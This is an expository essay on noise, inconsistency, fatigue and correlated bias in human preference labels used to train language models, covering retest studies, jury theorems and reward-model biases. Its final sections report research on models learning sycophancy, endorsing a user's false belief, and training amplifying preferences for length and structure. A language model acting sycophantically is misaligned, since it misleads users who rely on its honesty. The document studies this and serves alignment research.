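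The researchers looked for similar behaviour in two datasets where people gave ratings instead of choosing between responses. In PRISM, participants scored chatbot responses. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 annotators rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was. Software found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and they called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (36%) were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

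The PRISM figures are hard to interpret. In the paper's appendix, the same similarity threshold is applied to a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, and 55% are inconsistent. Also, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. The other 71 had different responses, which a person could reasonably score differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues also required that the same language model had written both responses. This left 44 cases in which someone had given the same item clearly different scores, with an average difference of 35 points. They sorted these cases into four types.

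| Type of response | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference: made up on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact: confusion or careless reading | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
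| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person | 63, 85 |

Only the four measurement artefacts clearly resemble the errors that C describes, where a right answer exists and the annotator misses it. An annotator judging the reply to "Hello" has little to get right or wrong. The neutral answer about Kanye West counts as balanced under one standard and evasive under another, and the annotator may have switched standards between the two occasions.

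These proportions depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. All 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges went into the first group, and Ghafouri and colleagues treat this pattern as support for their categories. But their typical profile of a non-attitude already included generic content. Someone who scored a greeting 10 may have misread the scale, which would be an ordinary mistake. The 44 cases are all inconsistent, so they can't show how often people contradict themselves on identical items.

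In PluriHarms, annotators never saw the same prompt twice, so the researchers studied seven pairs of similar prompts. A single researcher judged three of the pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. On those, an annotator's two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown, though these requests aren't word-for-word paraphrases. In the other four pairs, the same researcher judged one prompt to be worse. Annotators rated the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in 8% of cases.

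The inconsistency rates from PRISM and PluriHarms may overstate how often annotators would reverse a preference label, because ratings can change without changing the ranking. An annotator who gives every response 20 points less in the afternoon is inconsistent on every item by the 15-point rule, but still ranks the responses in the same order. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared the two formats with experts who judged visual appeal. Their rankings correlated more closely with the group consensus when they chose between two items (0.78 to 0.92) than when they rated each one (0.71 to 0.87). Some experts gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time and others 81%, a habit that affects ratings but not choices.

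### Lenient ratings and changed verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent annotators are more lenient. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by type of harm, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a group. They divided this by the variation expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random. The more consistent half of annotators, those with the lower ratios, gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the mean rating was −0.65.

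If inconsistent people lean towards leniency, symmetric flips are the wrong model. Their errors wouldn't cancel out, and more labels wouldn't remove the bias. But the ratio compares ratings of different prompts, so it doesn't measure self-contradiction. An annotator who rates five privacy prompts 10, 20, 40, 80 and 90 may be distinguishing carefully between mild and serious cases. Someone who rates all five above 90 looks more consistent and is also harsher. Part of the correlation may come from this difference in how people use the scale.

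The paper's appendix suggests that removing the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for fewer prompts than its best-known figure of 18.6%. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The published 18.6% seems to combine the two counts, although only the first comes from filtering out inconsistent people. The simulation had no randomly chosen half for comparison, so some of the 17 changes may simply reflect a different set of people judging borderline prompts.

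### Could a richer noise model absorb the pattern?

The most serious objection that Ghafouri and colleagues discuss is that researchers already have suitable tools, because a Bradley–Terry model can include a separate reliability for each annotator and a separate effect for each item. They accept that such models could fit the data, but reply that the four types of response need different treatment. A developer should discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct preferences on the spot, fix the task or screen annotators where there are measurement artefacts, and train on genuine preferences even when people disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a single scale of noise would hide these distinctions, and that a standard noise model handles a bias towards leniency poorly.

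The reply is only partly convincing. A model could give the greeting a C of 0.5, which already removes its labels from the calculation, and a two-coin model can represent lenient annotators. The greater difficulty is that one label per pair is not enough to estimate a separate reliability for each item. Repeated labels would make this possible, and they are the same diagnostics that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. Even with them, the model could show only that an answer is unstable, not whether a correct one exists.

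There is limited support for another objection, that inconsistencies average out in large datasets. In *Whose Gold*, crowdworkers and experts disagreed substantially on the same MultiPref items but ranked six language models in the same order. That agreement depended on the short list. With ten models, a similar amount of disagreement would change the ranking with a probability of 0.86. A reward model also learns from individual pairs, so agreement on an overall ranking is only weak evidence that inconsistencies don't affect it.

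Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as an explanation for the contradictions, which they say persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and content of the prompt. They also acknowledge that the diagnostics cost money, that human feedback may become less important, and that nobody knows how common these problems are or whether filtering would improve a reward model.

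### How much reliability depends on the comparison

Even the critics' data suggest that inconsistency depends more on the item than on the person. In the PluriHarms data, differences between types of harm accounted for about half of the variance that Ghafouri and colleagues modelled in their inconsistency ratio, and differences between annotators accounted for about a tenth. Annotators' age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of it. *PluriHarms* reports that such traits, together with the prompt's content, help explain how harmful people find a prompt. The two results are compatible because a person's background can shape what they prefer without affecting how consistent they are.

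*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human coders on text classification across 14 studies. On texts that divided the human coders, the models agreed with people much less often and disagreed most with each other. This suggests that the texts or the coding instructions were ambiguous, since careless human coders would not make the models disagree with each other.

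The best evidence from preference labels shows a smaller effect. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used 57,566 judgements from the HelpSteer3 dataset to test whether strong preferences from some annotators predicted another annotator's choice. The remaining annotator agreed about 4 percentage points more often when the others' preference was strong than when it was weak. The estimate is precise, but the test included only pairs where all the other annotators favoured the same response. This excluded many of the hardest comparisons, so the full range of reliability is probably wider.

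The way annotators read may also indicate that a comparison is hard. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded annotators' reading and found that those who went back and forth between two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others. Re-reading was more common among those who agreed with others, so extra reading isn't itself a sign of difficulty.

Pan and colleagues replace the single flip rate with an error probability for each item, written ρ(x), but they still define an error as a departure from a "true preference", so the change doesn't help with pairs on which people's preferences differ.

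If reliability varies between pairs, a retest also overestimates the average C. Suppose an annotator, like the teacher in the earlier Advise example, is 95% correct on the easy half of the pairs and 55% correct on the hard half, for an average C of 0.75. Self-agreement is 90.5% on the easy pairs and 50.5% on the hard ones, or 70.5% overall, which the formula converts to a C of 0.82. The estimate is too high because self-agreement rises faster than C as an annotator approaches perfect accuracy, which gives the easy pairs too much influence.

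In the October 2026 retest, a single consistency value of 0.80 would give every label a weight of 1.39. Separate values would give "slightly better" a weight of 0.88 and "much better" a weight of 1.70, if the difference between them is real. A Bradley–Terry model could fit the same self-agreement rates with score gaps of 0.88 and 1.70. On that reading, people changed their minds more often about slight preferences because they found the two responses nearly equal, and no label was necessarily a mistake.

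A single C for a preference dataset therefore averages over mistakes on clear pairs, inconsistent answers on close ones, lasting differences in taste, and answers that reflect no preference. It also depends on which pairs the developers choose to have labeled. If three-quarters of the pairs were hard instead of half, the annotator in the example above would have an average C of 0.65 instead of 0.75, despite being just as careful.

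## Do fatigue and frustration change an annotator's error rate?

Advise gives the last label of a long session the same weight as the first, and so does a model of preference labels that uses a single flip rate. Annotators get tired, bored and annoyed, which may make their late labels worse. C falls, in the sense that Advise assumes, only if the annotator's answers become more random. A tired annotator may instead answer less often or rely on a shortcut, such as choosing the longer response.

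### Silence, guesses and shortcuts

An annotator who answers less often provides less evidence, but each label is as reliable as before. If a teacher with C = 0.85 comments on half as many moves, the agent learns more slowly, but Advise still gives every label the correct weight. Fatigue is more likely to affect the answers themselves when a preference annotator has to answer every comparison.

Suppose an annotator who is normally right on 85% of pairs gets tired and stops reading 40% of them. If they guess on those pairs, their accuracy falls to 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.71. If they always choose the longer response on those pairs, and it is better in half of them, their accuracy is also 0.71, but their errors on the unread pairs all occur where the shorter response is better.

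| Annotator | Accuracy when the longer response is better | Accuracy when the shorter response is better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every pair | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Guesses on 40% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Picks the longer response on 40% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

A correction for random flips with ε = 0.29 works for the annotator who guesses but not for the one who goes by length. When the shorter response is better, the second annotator picks it only 51% of the time, and the correction raises that to 52%. A reward model trained on such labels would learn to favour length, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

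Always choosing the response on the left does less harm than choosing by length, provided developers randomise the sides. Each response then has an even chance of being on the left, so the annotator is in effect guessing. Developers can't randomise length because it is part of the response.

### Feedback that changes as the learner improves

Most of the evidence on tired teachers comes from research on interactive reinforcement learning, where a person gives feedback while an agent learns. In their discussion of fatigue in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) report that people give less feedback over time and that it becomes less positive. They treat the drop in praise as a drop in quality. But criticism can be just as accurate as praise, so a teacher who praises less isn't necessarily making more mistakes.

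There is another explanation for the decline. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The dog followed a script. In the first two rounds it walked straight through the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the participant's group. In the third round every dog took the safe detour. Participants rated each step from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (strong praise), and the researchers compared ratings of the first step in the third round.

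| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the same step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

The step was the same for everyone, but people tended to praise it when it improved on bad behaviour and criticise it otherwise. Fatigue can't easily explain the difference, because all three groups had trained the dog for the same number of rounds. Praise for the start of a detour is a mistake when measured against the best route, so a teacher's C for this step would rise as the dog improved, even if the teacher paid no more attention than before.

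MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the agent currently does in that state. If three moves are worth 0, 5 and 10 points, the middle one has an advantage of about 5 and earns praise when the agent nearly always makes the worst move, but has an advantage of about −5 and earns criticism when the agent nearly always makes the best one. The best move's advantage shrinks from 10 to 0 as the agent adopts it, so a teacher who follows this rule gradually stops praising it even without being tired. They accept that fatigue could also explain why feedback tapers off. They name Policy Shaping among the algorithms that wrongly assume feedback doesn't depend on the agent's current behaviour.

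If an annotator's standards rise as a language model improves, this should affect preference labels less than ratings of single responses. The annotator applies the higher standard to both responses in a pair, and so still prefers the better one.

### Boredom and frustration

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier findings that people became frustrated and bored when a learning system asked them too many questions. Some said the questions made them "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz had looked for less tiresome arrangements in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (2010), designing robots that asked a question on every turn, only under certain conditions, or only on request. An annotator whose mind has wandered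 may well start to guess, but these self-reports don't show how many more mistakes people made.

Bignold and colleagues measured accuracy in their own trial, where 20 students helped an agent drive an underpowered car out of a valley. Ten students judged the agent's last action with a yes or no, and the other ten told it whether to go left or right next. The yes-or-no answers were only about half as accurate as the recommendations. The recommendations could be at most 100% accurate, so the C of the yes-or-no answers must have been about 0.5 or lower.

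The researchers suspect that delay, rather than boredom, caused the errors. Students had half a second to respond, and by then the agent had often chosen a different action, so a "no" meant for one action was applied to the next. A late "left" was usually still good advice, because the best direction changes only when the car turns round. Bignold and colleagues didn't track accuracy over time, so we can't tell whether it fell as students tired. But the trial does show that an interface can make a teacher's labels unreliable even without fatigue.

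*Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018) measured frustration in people using policy shaping. Twenty-four people without machine learning expertise each trained two agents to rescue an injured person from a radiation leak in a simulated world. One agent used policy shaping and learned from spoken praise and criticism. The other moved for several steps in whatever direction the person spoke, such as "right". Half of the participants trained the policy-shaping agent first. Participants rated the policy-shaping agent significantly more frustrating, slower to respond and less intelligent on scales from 0 to 10.

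One likely reason is that an agent using Advise often tries something else after praise. In the earlier example of four moves and a single "right" label, lowering C to 0.7 would make the agent repeat the praised move only 44% of the time. Krening notes that people became more frustrated when the agent followed their advice only some of the time, because it seemed to disregard them. A designer who lowers C to guard against teachers' mistakes may therefore make the agent more annoying to teach. If annoyed teachers also make more mistakes, lowering C would cause some of the errors it was meant to allow for.

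That last step is only a hypothesis. Krening found no significant difference in how much input people gave the two agents and didn't report how often their feedback was correct. Even a count of wrong labels would have been hard to interpret, because the speech recognition and sentiment analysis software that classified each comment as praise or criticism could also make mistakes. The parallel with language models is also loose, because preference annotators don't usually watch a model respond to each label. They have less reason to feel ignored, though repetitive or distressing work may frustrate them in other ways.

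### Ten weeks of sentiment labels

Text annotation is closer to preference labelling, since people work through a long list of items instead of watching an agent learn. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) studied three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, the students labelled seven batches between March and May.

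Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five possible labels, this means two annotators agreed on about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end. C would have fallen from about 0.97 to 0.80 if each tweet had one correct label, errors were independent, and annotators confused only two labels with each other. The condition about two labels is roughly true, because most disagreements were between negative and neutral. It is more doubtful that each tweet had one correct label, since Abdulmumin and colleagues regard many of those tweets as ambiguous.

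They also looked for "autopilot" labelling, in which an annotator repeats the same label without thinking. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training round to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, with a clear trend for two of the three students. This is the closest thing here to evidence of a shortcut, but some of the growth could come from a change in the tweets. The final dataset is 42% negative, 43% neutral and 15% positive, so two tweets drawn at random have the same label 38% of the time. Even a perfect annotator would produce runs averaging 1/(1 − 0.38), or about 1.6. In a batch split evenly between negative and neutral tweets, the average would be 2.

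Labelling speed was a poor guide to quality. The typical gap between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of this drop came between the first two batches, probably because the students were getting used to the task. Agreement was stable over those batches. It fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth, after speed had levelled off.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet.

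| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues point out that the later batches coincided with coursework deadlines and the end of the semester, when the students spread their work over more days. That could have made them less careful or let their standards drift apart. The high early agreement could also have come from students conferring. They were supposed to work independently, but three people who label the same tweet within a minute may be sitting together and talking. Their agreement would then be high whether or not they were right, and part of the later fall in agreement would come from working apart.

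The study therefore shows that agreement can fall substantially during a project, but it doesn't show that accuracy fell. It also covers weeks of intermittent work rather than one tiring session.

### Preference labels within a session

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports how quickly the quality of preference labels fell over long sessions. Fifteen professional annotators worked in three groups of five. One group chose the better of two responses, another used a five-point scale, and the third used sliders to record support for and opposition to each response. Quality fell by 0.08 per hour with simple choices, 0.06 with the scale and 0.03 with the sliders, which are Du's own method.

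Du doesn't define "quality" where these rates appear and gives no margins of error. If it meant C, an annotator who began at 0.85 would be down to 0.65 after two and a half hours. Each group had five people, so one who tires quickly could account for much of the difference between groups. Annotators using the sliders also took 38 seconds per pair, compared with 45 for those making a single choice, which is surprising because the sliders require more input. The evidence is too weak to use these rates as estimates of how fast C falls.

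Other figures for fatigue are assumptions. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) tested a system that considers mood and tiredness when choosing who labels an item. The annotators were simulated, and the simulation was programmed so that fatigue worsened their performance by 2% or 4%. The test can show whether the system copes with tired annotators, but not how much tiredness affects real ones.

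None of the studies covered here measures whether frustration makes preference annotators less accurate, or whether tired annotators rely more on a response's position or length. The retests of preference labels described earlier don't measure these effects either, because they compare choices made days apart.

### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress biases annotators' choices in a particular direction. They define a rater state shift as a sustained, systematic change in an annotator's condition, including mood and attention, during the work. It becomes a rater state confound when the recorded label reflects that condition instead of a stable judgement of the responses. If many annotators work under the same conditions and shift together, the result is correlated rater state bias.

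Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that annotators under prolonged strain come to prefer responses that immediately acknowledge feelings, validate them unconditionally and delay practical advice. They base this on research showing that people use their mood as information in making judgments, and on attachment theory, which holds that distress makes people seek closeness and safety. They make five predictions.

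1. The longer annotators' total exposure to the content they label, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
2. Models show this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral questions.
3. Models whose annotators worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
4. When users are in distress, affected models offer more validation relative to advice and resources.
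5. On borderline safety prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models are more likely to offer support than a standard refusal.

Averaging over more labels would not remove such a bias. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a fifth of labels come from strained annotators, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response. If other annotators are evenly split, that response gets 50% + 0.2 × 15% = 53% of the labels. A reward model fit to these labels would score the validating response 0.12 higher than the alternative. With a weak drift penalty (k = 0.1), the trained language model's odds of giving the validating response over the alternative would then be 3.3 times what they would have been without the bias. If the same fifth of annotators had guessed at random instead, the split would have stayed at 50%.

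Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that preference annotators underwent such a change, or that it affected any particular model's training data. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have faced violent material, heavy workloads and little psychological support. Some of those workers may also compare responses, and preference work can involve distressing prompts, but public sources don't show how common either is.

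Only the prediction about exposure concerns annotators directly, and testing it requires companies' private records. The others concern the behaviour of finished models, which could have many causes; Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk mention deliberate design and system prompts. The prediction about trauma and loneliness is especially easy to satisfy, because a well-rested annotator might also want a chatbot to comfort a grieving person and answer a tax question plainly. Confirming it could rule out that a model is equally warm about everything, but couldn't show that strained annotators were the cause. The pilot study Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, on three versions of the open model Tülu 3, would check only whether their measures of emotional style work.

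### What a falling C would do

Suppose an annotator's answers become more random and C falls steadily from 0.85 to 0.65 during a session. The average is 0.75, so a designer who measured accuracy over the whole session would use that value. The table shows the effect in Advise.

| Point in session | True C | Proper weight of a label | Weight with C fixed at 0.75 | Proper P(good) after 2 net "right" | P(good) with C fixed at 0.75 |
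|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.85 | 1.73 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Middle | 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| End | 0.65 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

A fixed C can even reverse the conclusion about whether an action is good. If an action gets one "right" label at the start and two "wrong" labels at the end, the fixed C gives a net count of −1 and a probability of 0.25 that the action is good. With the proper weights, the early label outweighs the two late ones, so the log-odds are 1.73 − 2 × 0.62 = 0.50 and the probability is 0.62.

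An agent's designer can't easily spread this problem evenly across states, because the agent has to learn the early part of a task before it reaches the rest. In the car experiment, for example, the agents reached the far edges of the valley only once they drove well. Labels for such states come from a teacher who has already been working for some time.

Developers of language models can shuffle the comparisons so that every kind of pair is equally likely at any point in the session. Each kind then has the same average flip rate of 0.25, and a correction with ε = 0.25 is right on average. But this approach loses information, because a label from the end of the session is worth less than a fifth of one from the start, by the rule that the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)².

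Without shuffling, the fixed correction is biased. Suppose annotators always see the safety prompts last, when C is 0.65, and one response in a pair is clearly better. That response wins 65% of the labels, and the correction raises its share only to 80%. In an equally clear pair at the start, the better response wins 85% of the labels, and the correction would raise its share to 120%, which is impossible. The reward model would then learn weaker preferences about safety than about whatever came first, only because of the order of the prompts.

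## What happens when annotators make the same mistakes?

The 2015 footnote by Cederborg and colleagues is about one teacher who repeats a mistake. Preference labels come from many people, whose errors can also be correlated in other ways.

| Link between errors | Example | Labels that don't help |
|---|---|---|
| One person repeats an error on an item | An annotator who believes a myth rejects the correct answer every time | More labels from that person |
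| One item misleads several people | A proof with a subtle flaw convinces most readers | More labels on that item from similar people |
| One bias runs through many items | Annotators tend to choose the longer response | More labels on any item from people with that bias |

Developers rarely ask the same annotator about the same pair twice, so an annotator repeating the same error matters less in RLHF than in policy shaping. A bias that affects many pairs matters more, because a reward model learns from thousands of pairs at once and picks up whatever their errors have in common.

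Annotators' errors can be correlated even if they never talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes that correlate people's votes: shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat. Annotators on one project read the same responses under the same guidelines, often in the same interface.

### Unanimous and wrong

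Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, states that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the accuracy of their majority rises toward 100% as more of them vote. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that the majority is right when it leads by d votes as 1/(1 + (q/p)^d), where p is each voter's accuracy and q is 1 − p. This is the Advise formula with C = p and Δ = d.

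Suppose that annotators are right on 70% of comparisons. If their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. Now suppose that a fifth of the comparisons mislead people, and each annotator is right on only 20% of those and 82.5% of the rest. Average accuracy is still 70% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.825), but a majority of five is right less than 84% of the time.

| Annotators per comparison | Majority accuracy, independent errors | Majority accuracy, a fifth of items misleading |
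|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 78% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |
| Very many | 100% | 80% |

The majority vote can't exceed 80% accuracy because adding annotators lowers its accuracy on the misleading items, from 20% with one annotator to 6% with a majority vote of five. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a group grows, its error rate approaches the share of situations in which its members are more likely to be wrong than right.

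Shared mistakes harm confidence estimates more than accuracy. All five annotators are right with probability 0.8 × 0.825⁵ + 0.2 × 0.2⁵ = 0.306 and all five are wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.175⁵ + 0.2 × 0.8⁵ = 0.066. Five matching labels are therefore right 82% of the time, while the formula with C = 0.7 gives 98.6%.

| Vote among five | Confidence from the formula, C = 0.7 | Correct confidence |
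|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 98.6% | 82% |
| 4 to 1 | 93% | 79% |
| 3 to 2 | 70% | 68% |

The formula is nearly accurate when votes are close and most wrong when they are unanimous, which is when a developer would be most inclined to trust the labels. For ten unanimous labels, it gives 99.98%, but the correct figure is 84%.

The labels in this example are independent once we know whether an item is misleading, but the jury theorem still doesn't apply, because it needs accuracy above 50% and accuracy on the misleading items is 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between the theorem's two assumptions. Independence is plausible only if we take all the common causes into account, and some combinations of those causes will mislead almost everyone. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who call voter independence "notoriously violated", prove a more modest theorem in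 which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. The example fits this theorem, since 80% is better than 70%.

### How many independent labels is a group worth?

Statisticians often summarise dependence with a correlation, ρ, between the labels of two people in the same group. If ρ is the same for every pair, the average of n labels has 1 + (n − 1)ρ times the variance it would have if the labels were independent. Dividing n by this factor, called the design effect, gives the effective sample size.

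Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate the effect of shared mistakes with 1,000 annotators who give one label each and work in groups of 200, such as people employed by the same vendor. If ρ, the correlation between labels within a group, is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, and the 1,000 annotators count as about 48 independent ones. The standard error of an even split rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points. A single group, however large, counts as at most 1/ρ, or 10, independent annotators, so it is better to recruit more groups than to enlarge existing ones. With the same ρ, 1,000 annotators in a hundred groups of ten would count as about 526.

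The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators, so the figure of 48 shows only how much a modest correlation could matter.

Correlation between labels is a different problem from average bias. Suppose two responses are equally good. If every annotator independently chooses the longer one with probability 0.53, the labels are uncorrelated and the design effect is 1, but adding more annotators or teams only measures the biased 53% more precisely. If instead half of the teams choose the longer response 60% of the time and the other half 40%, labels within a team are correlated, but recruiting more teams brings the measured average closer to an unbiased 50%. Under the rater-state hypothesis, strain could cause either problem or both.

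*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews work by Kaniovski showing that the same pairwise correlations can produce very different majority accuracies. Suppose there are two sets of comparisons, and in each set annotators have an average accuracy of 70% and the correlation between their errors is 0.23. In the first set, accuracy is 52% on three-fifths of the items and 97% on the rest. In the second, it is 26% on a fifth of the items and 81% on the rest. With 101 annotators, the majority is right about 80% of the time in both sets. With 10,001, it is right almost always in the first set and still 80% of the time in the second, because only the second contains items that most annotators get wrong.

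The best measurements come from language models used as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers classify how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99%. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

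Kohli also tried weighting judges by accuracy and using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rate separately for each true answer. Such methods closed at most 11% of the gap, even when they had access to the correct answers. They resemble giving each annotator a separate consistency parameter C, which improves the weights but still counts a shared mistake several times. On a preference task, the nine judges again counted as only about two independent judges.

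These results don't transfer directly to people. On the same three classification datasets, Kohli's effective number of votes for human annotators was higher, between 4.0 and 5.8. However, the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so any mistake or bias that most people share would count as correct.

### Length, style and flattery

Annotators share some habits. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, which combines several preference datasets. When only one of the two responses used a structured format such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The structured responses may also have been better, so these percentages don't show that anyone made a mistake.

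The researchers had a language model rewrite responses to add one feature at a time, so that they could separate style from quality. The features were length, structure, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. They compared people's choices with those of four reward models trained on Skywork data, using 100 pairs for each feature and three human judgements per pair. The reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

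Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the reward models as magnifying patterns in their training data. This is plausible for jargon, where a slight imbalance in the labels became a strong preference in the models. But the two correlations have opposite signs, so the models weren't magnifying people's judgments of the rewritten pairs. A likely explanation is that jargon and good answers often occur together in ordinary training data, so annotators can choose correctly every time and still produce labels that misleadingly link jargon to quality. For structure, the models agreed with people on about 85% of pairs, so they seem to have learned a preference that people share.

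Random label errors can also cause a systematic error in a reward model by making it rely more on such clues. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping up to half of the labels. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. At that point the labels contain no information about quality or length, so this preference for long responses can't have come from the annotators.

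The evidence on flattery is less clear. In the rewritten pairs about questions that express an opinion, people chose the more agreeable response only about half the time, while language models used as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Sharma et al. (2024) found that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's beliefs, after controlling for its truthfulness and other qualities. The two findings may differ because praising a user's question isn't the same as endorsing a false belief.

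### How training enlarges a small bias

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a slight preference for agreement in the labels can become a large one in the trained model. It defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief the user has expressed.

Suppose a language model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time before training, so the odds of agreement are 0.25. If annotators choose the agreeing answer 53% of the time, the score gap is 0.12, as in the example of strained annotators. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.12/k).

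| Drift penalty k | Odds multiplied by | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 73% |

The effect also depends on how often the model agrees with the false belief at the start. If it agrees only 1% of the time, the same gap at k = 0.1 raises agreement to 3%, because training has little to amplify.

In practice, agreeing answers don't all get the same score, so the average gap can be misleading. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and 5% score 3. Agreeing answers score much lower on average, and at k = 1 training lowers agreement from 20% to 15%. But at k = 0.5, the few high-scoring answers gain so much probability that agreement rises to 42%. A developer who checked only the reward model's average scores would not expect this increase.

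Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. When the Bradley–Terry model fits people's preferences, the average score gap has the same sign as the average log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing answer. That sign can be negative even when the agreeing answer wins most pairs. If agreement wins 55% of the labels on nine pairs out of ten and only 2% on the tenth, the average log-odds are −0.21, so the reward model scores correcting answers higher on average.

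The researchers then looked for such gaps in public reward models. They took factual questions and added either a hesitant wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They also sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement scored higher and decreased on the others.

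This is good evidence that optimisation enlarges whatever preference a reward model already has. It is weaker evidence about annotators, because the experiment started from finished reward models and didn't examine the labels behind them. Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators might favour agreement because the agreeing answer seems more supportive, or because they share the user's false belief. They conjecture that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. A developer could test this by giving the same pairs to someone else.

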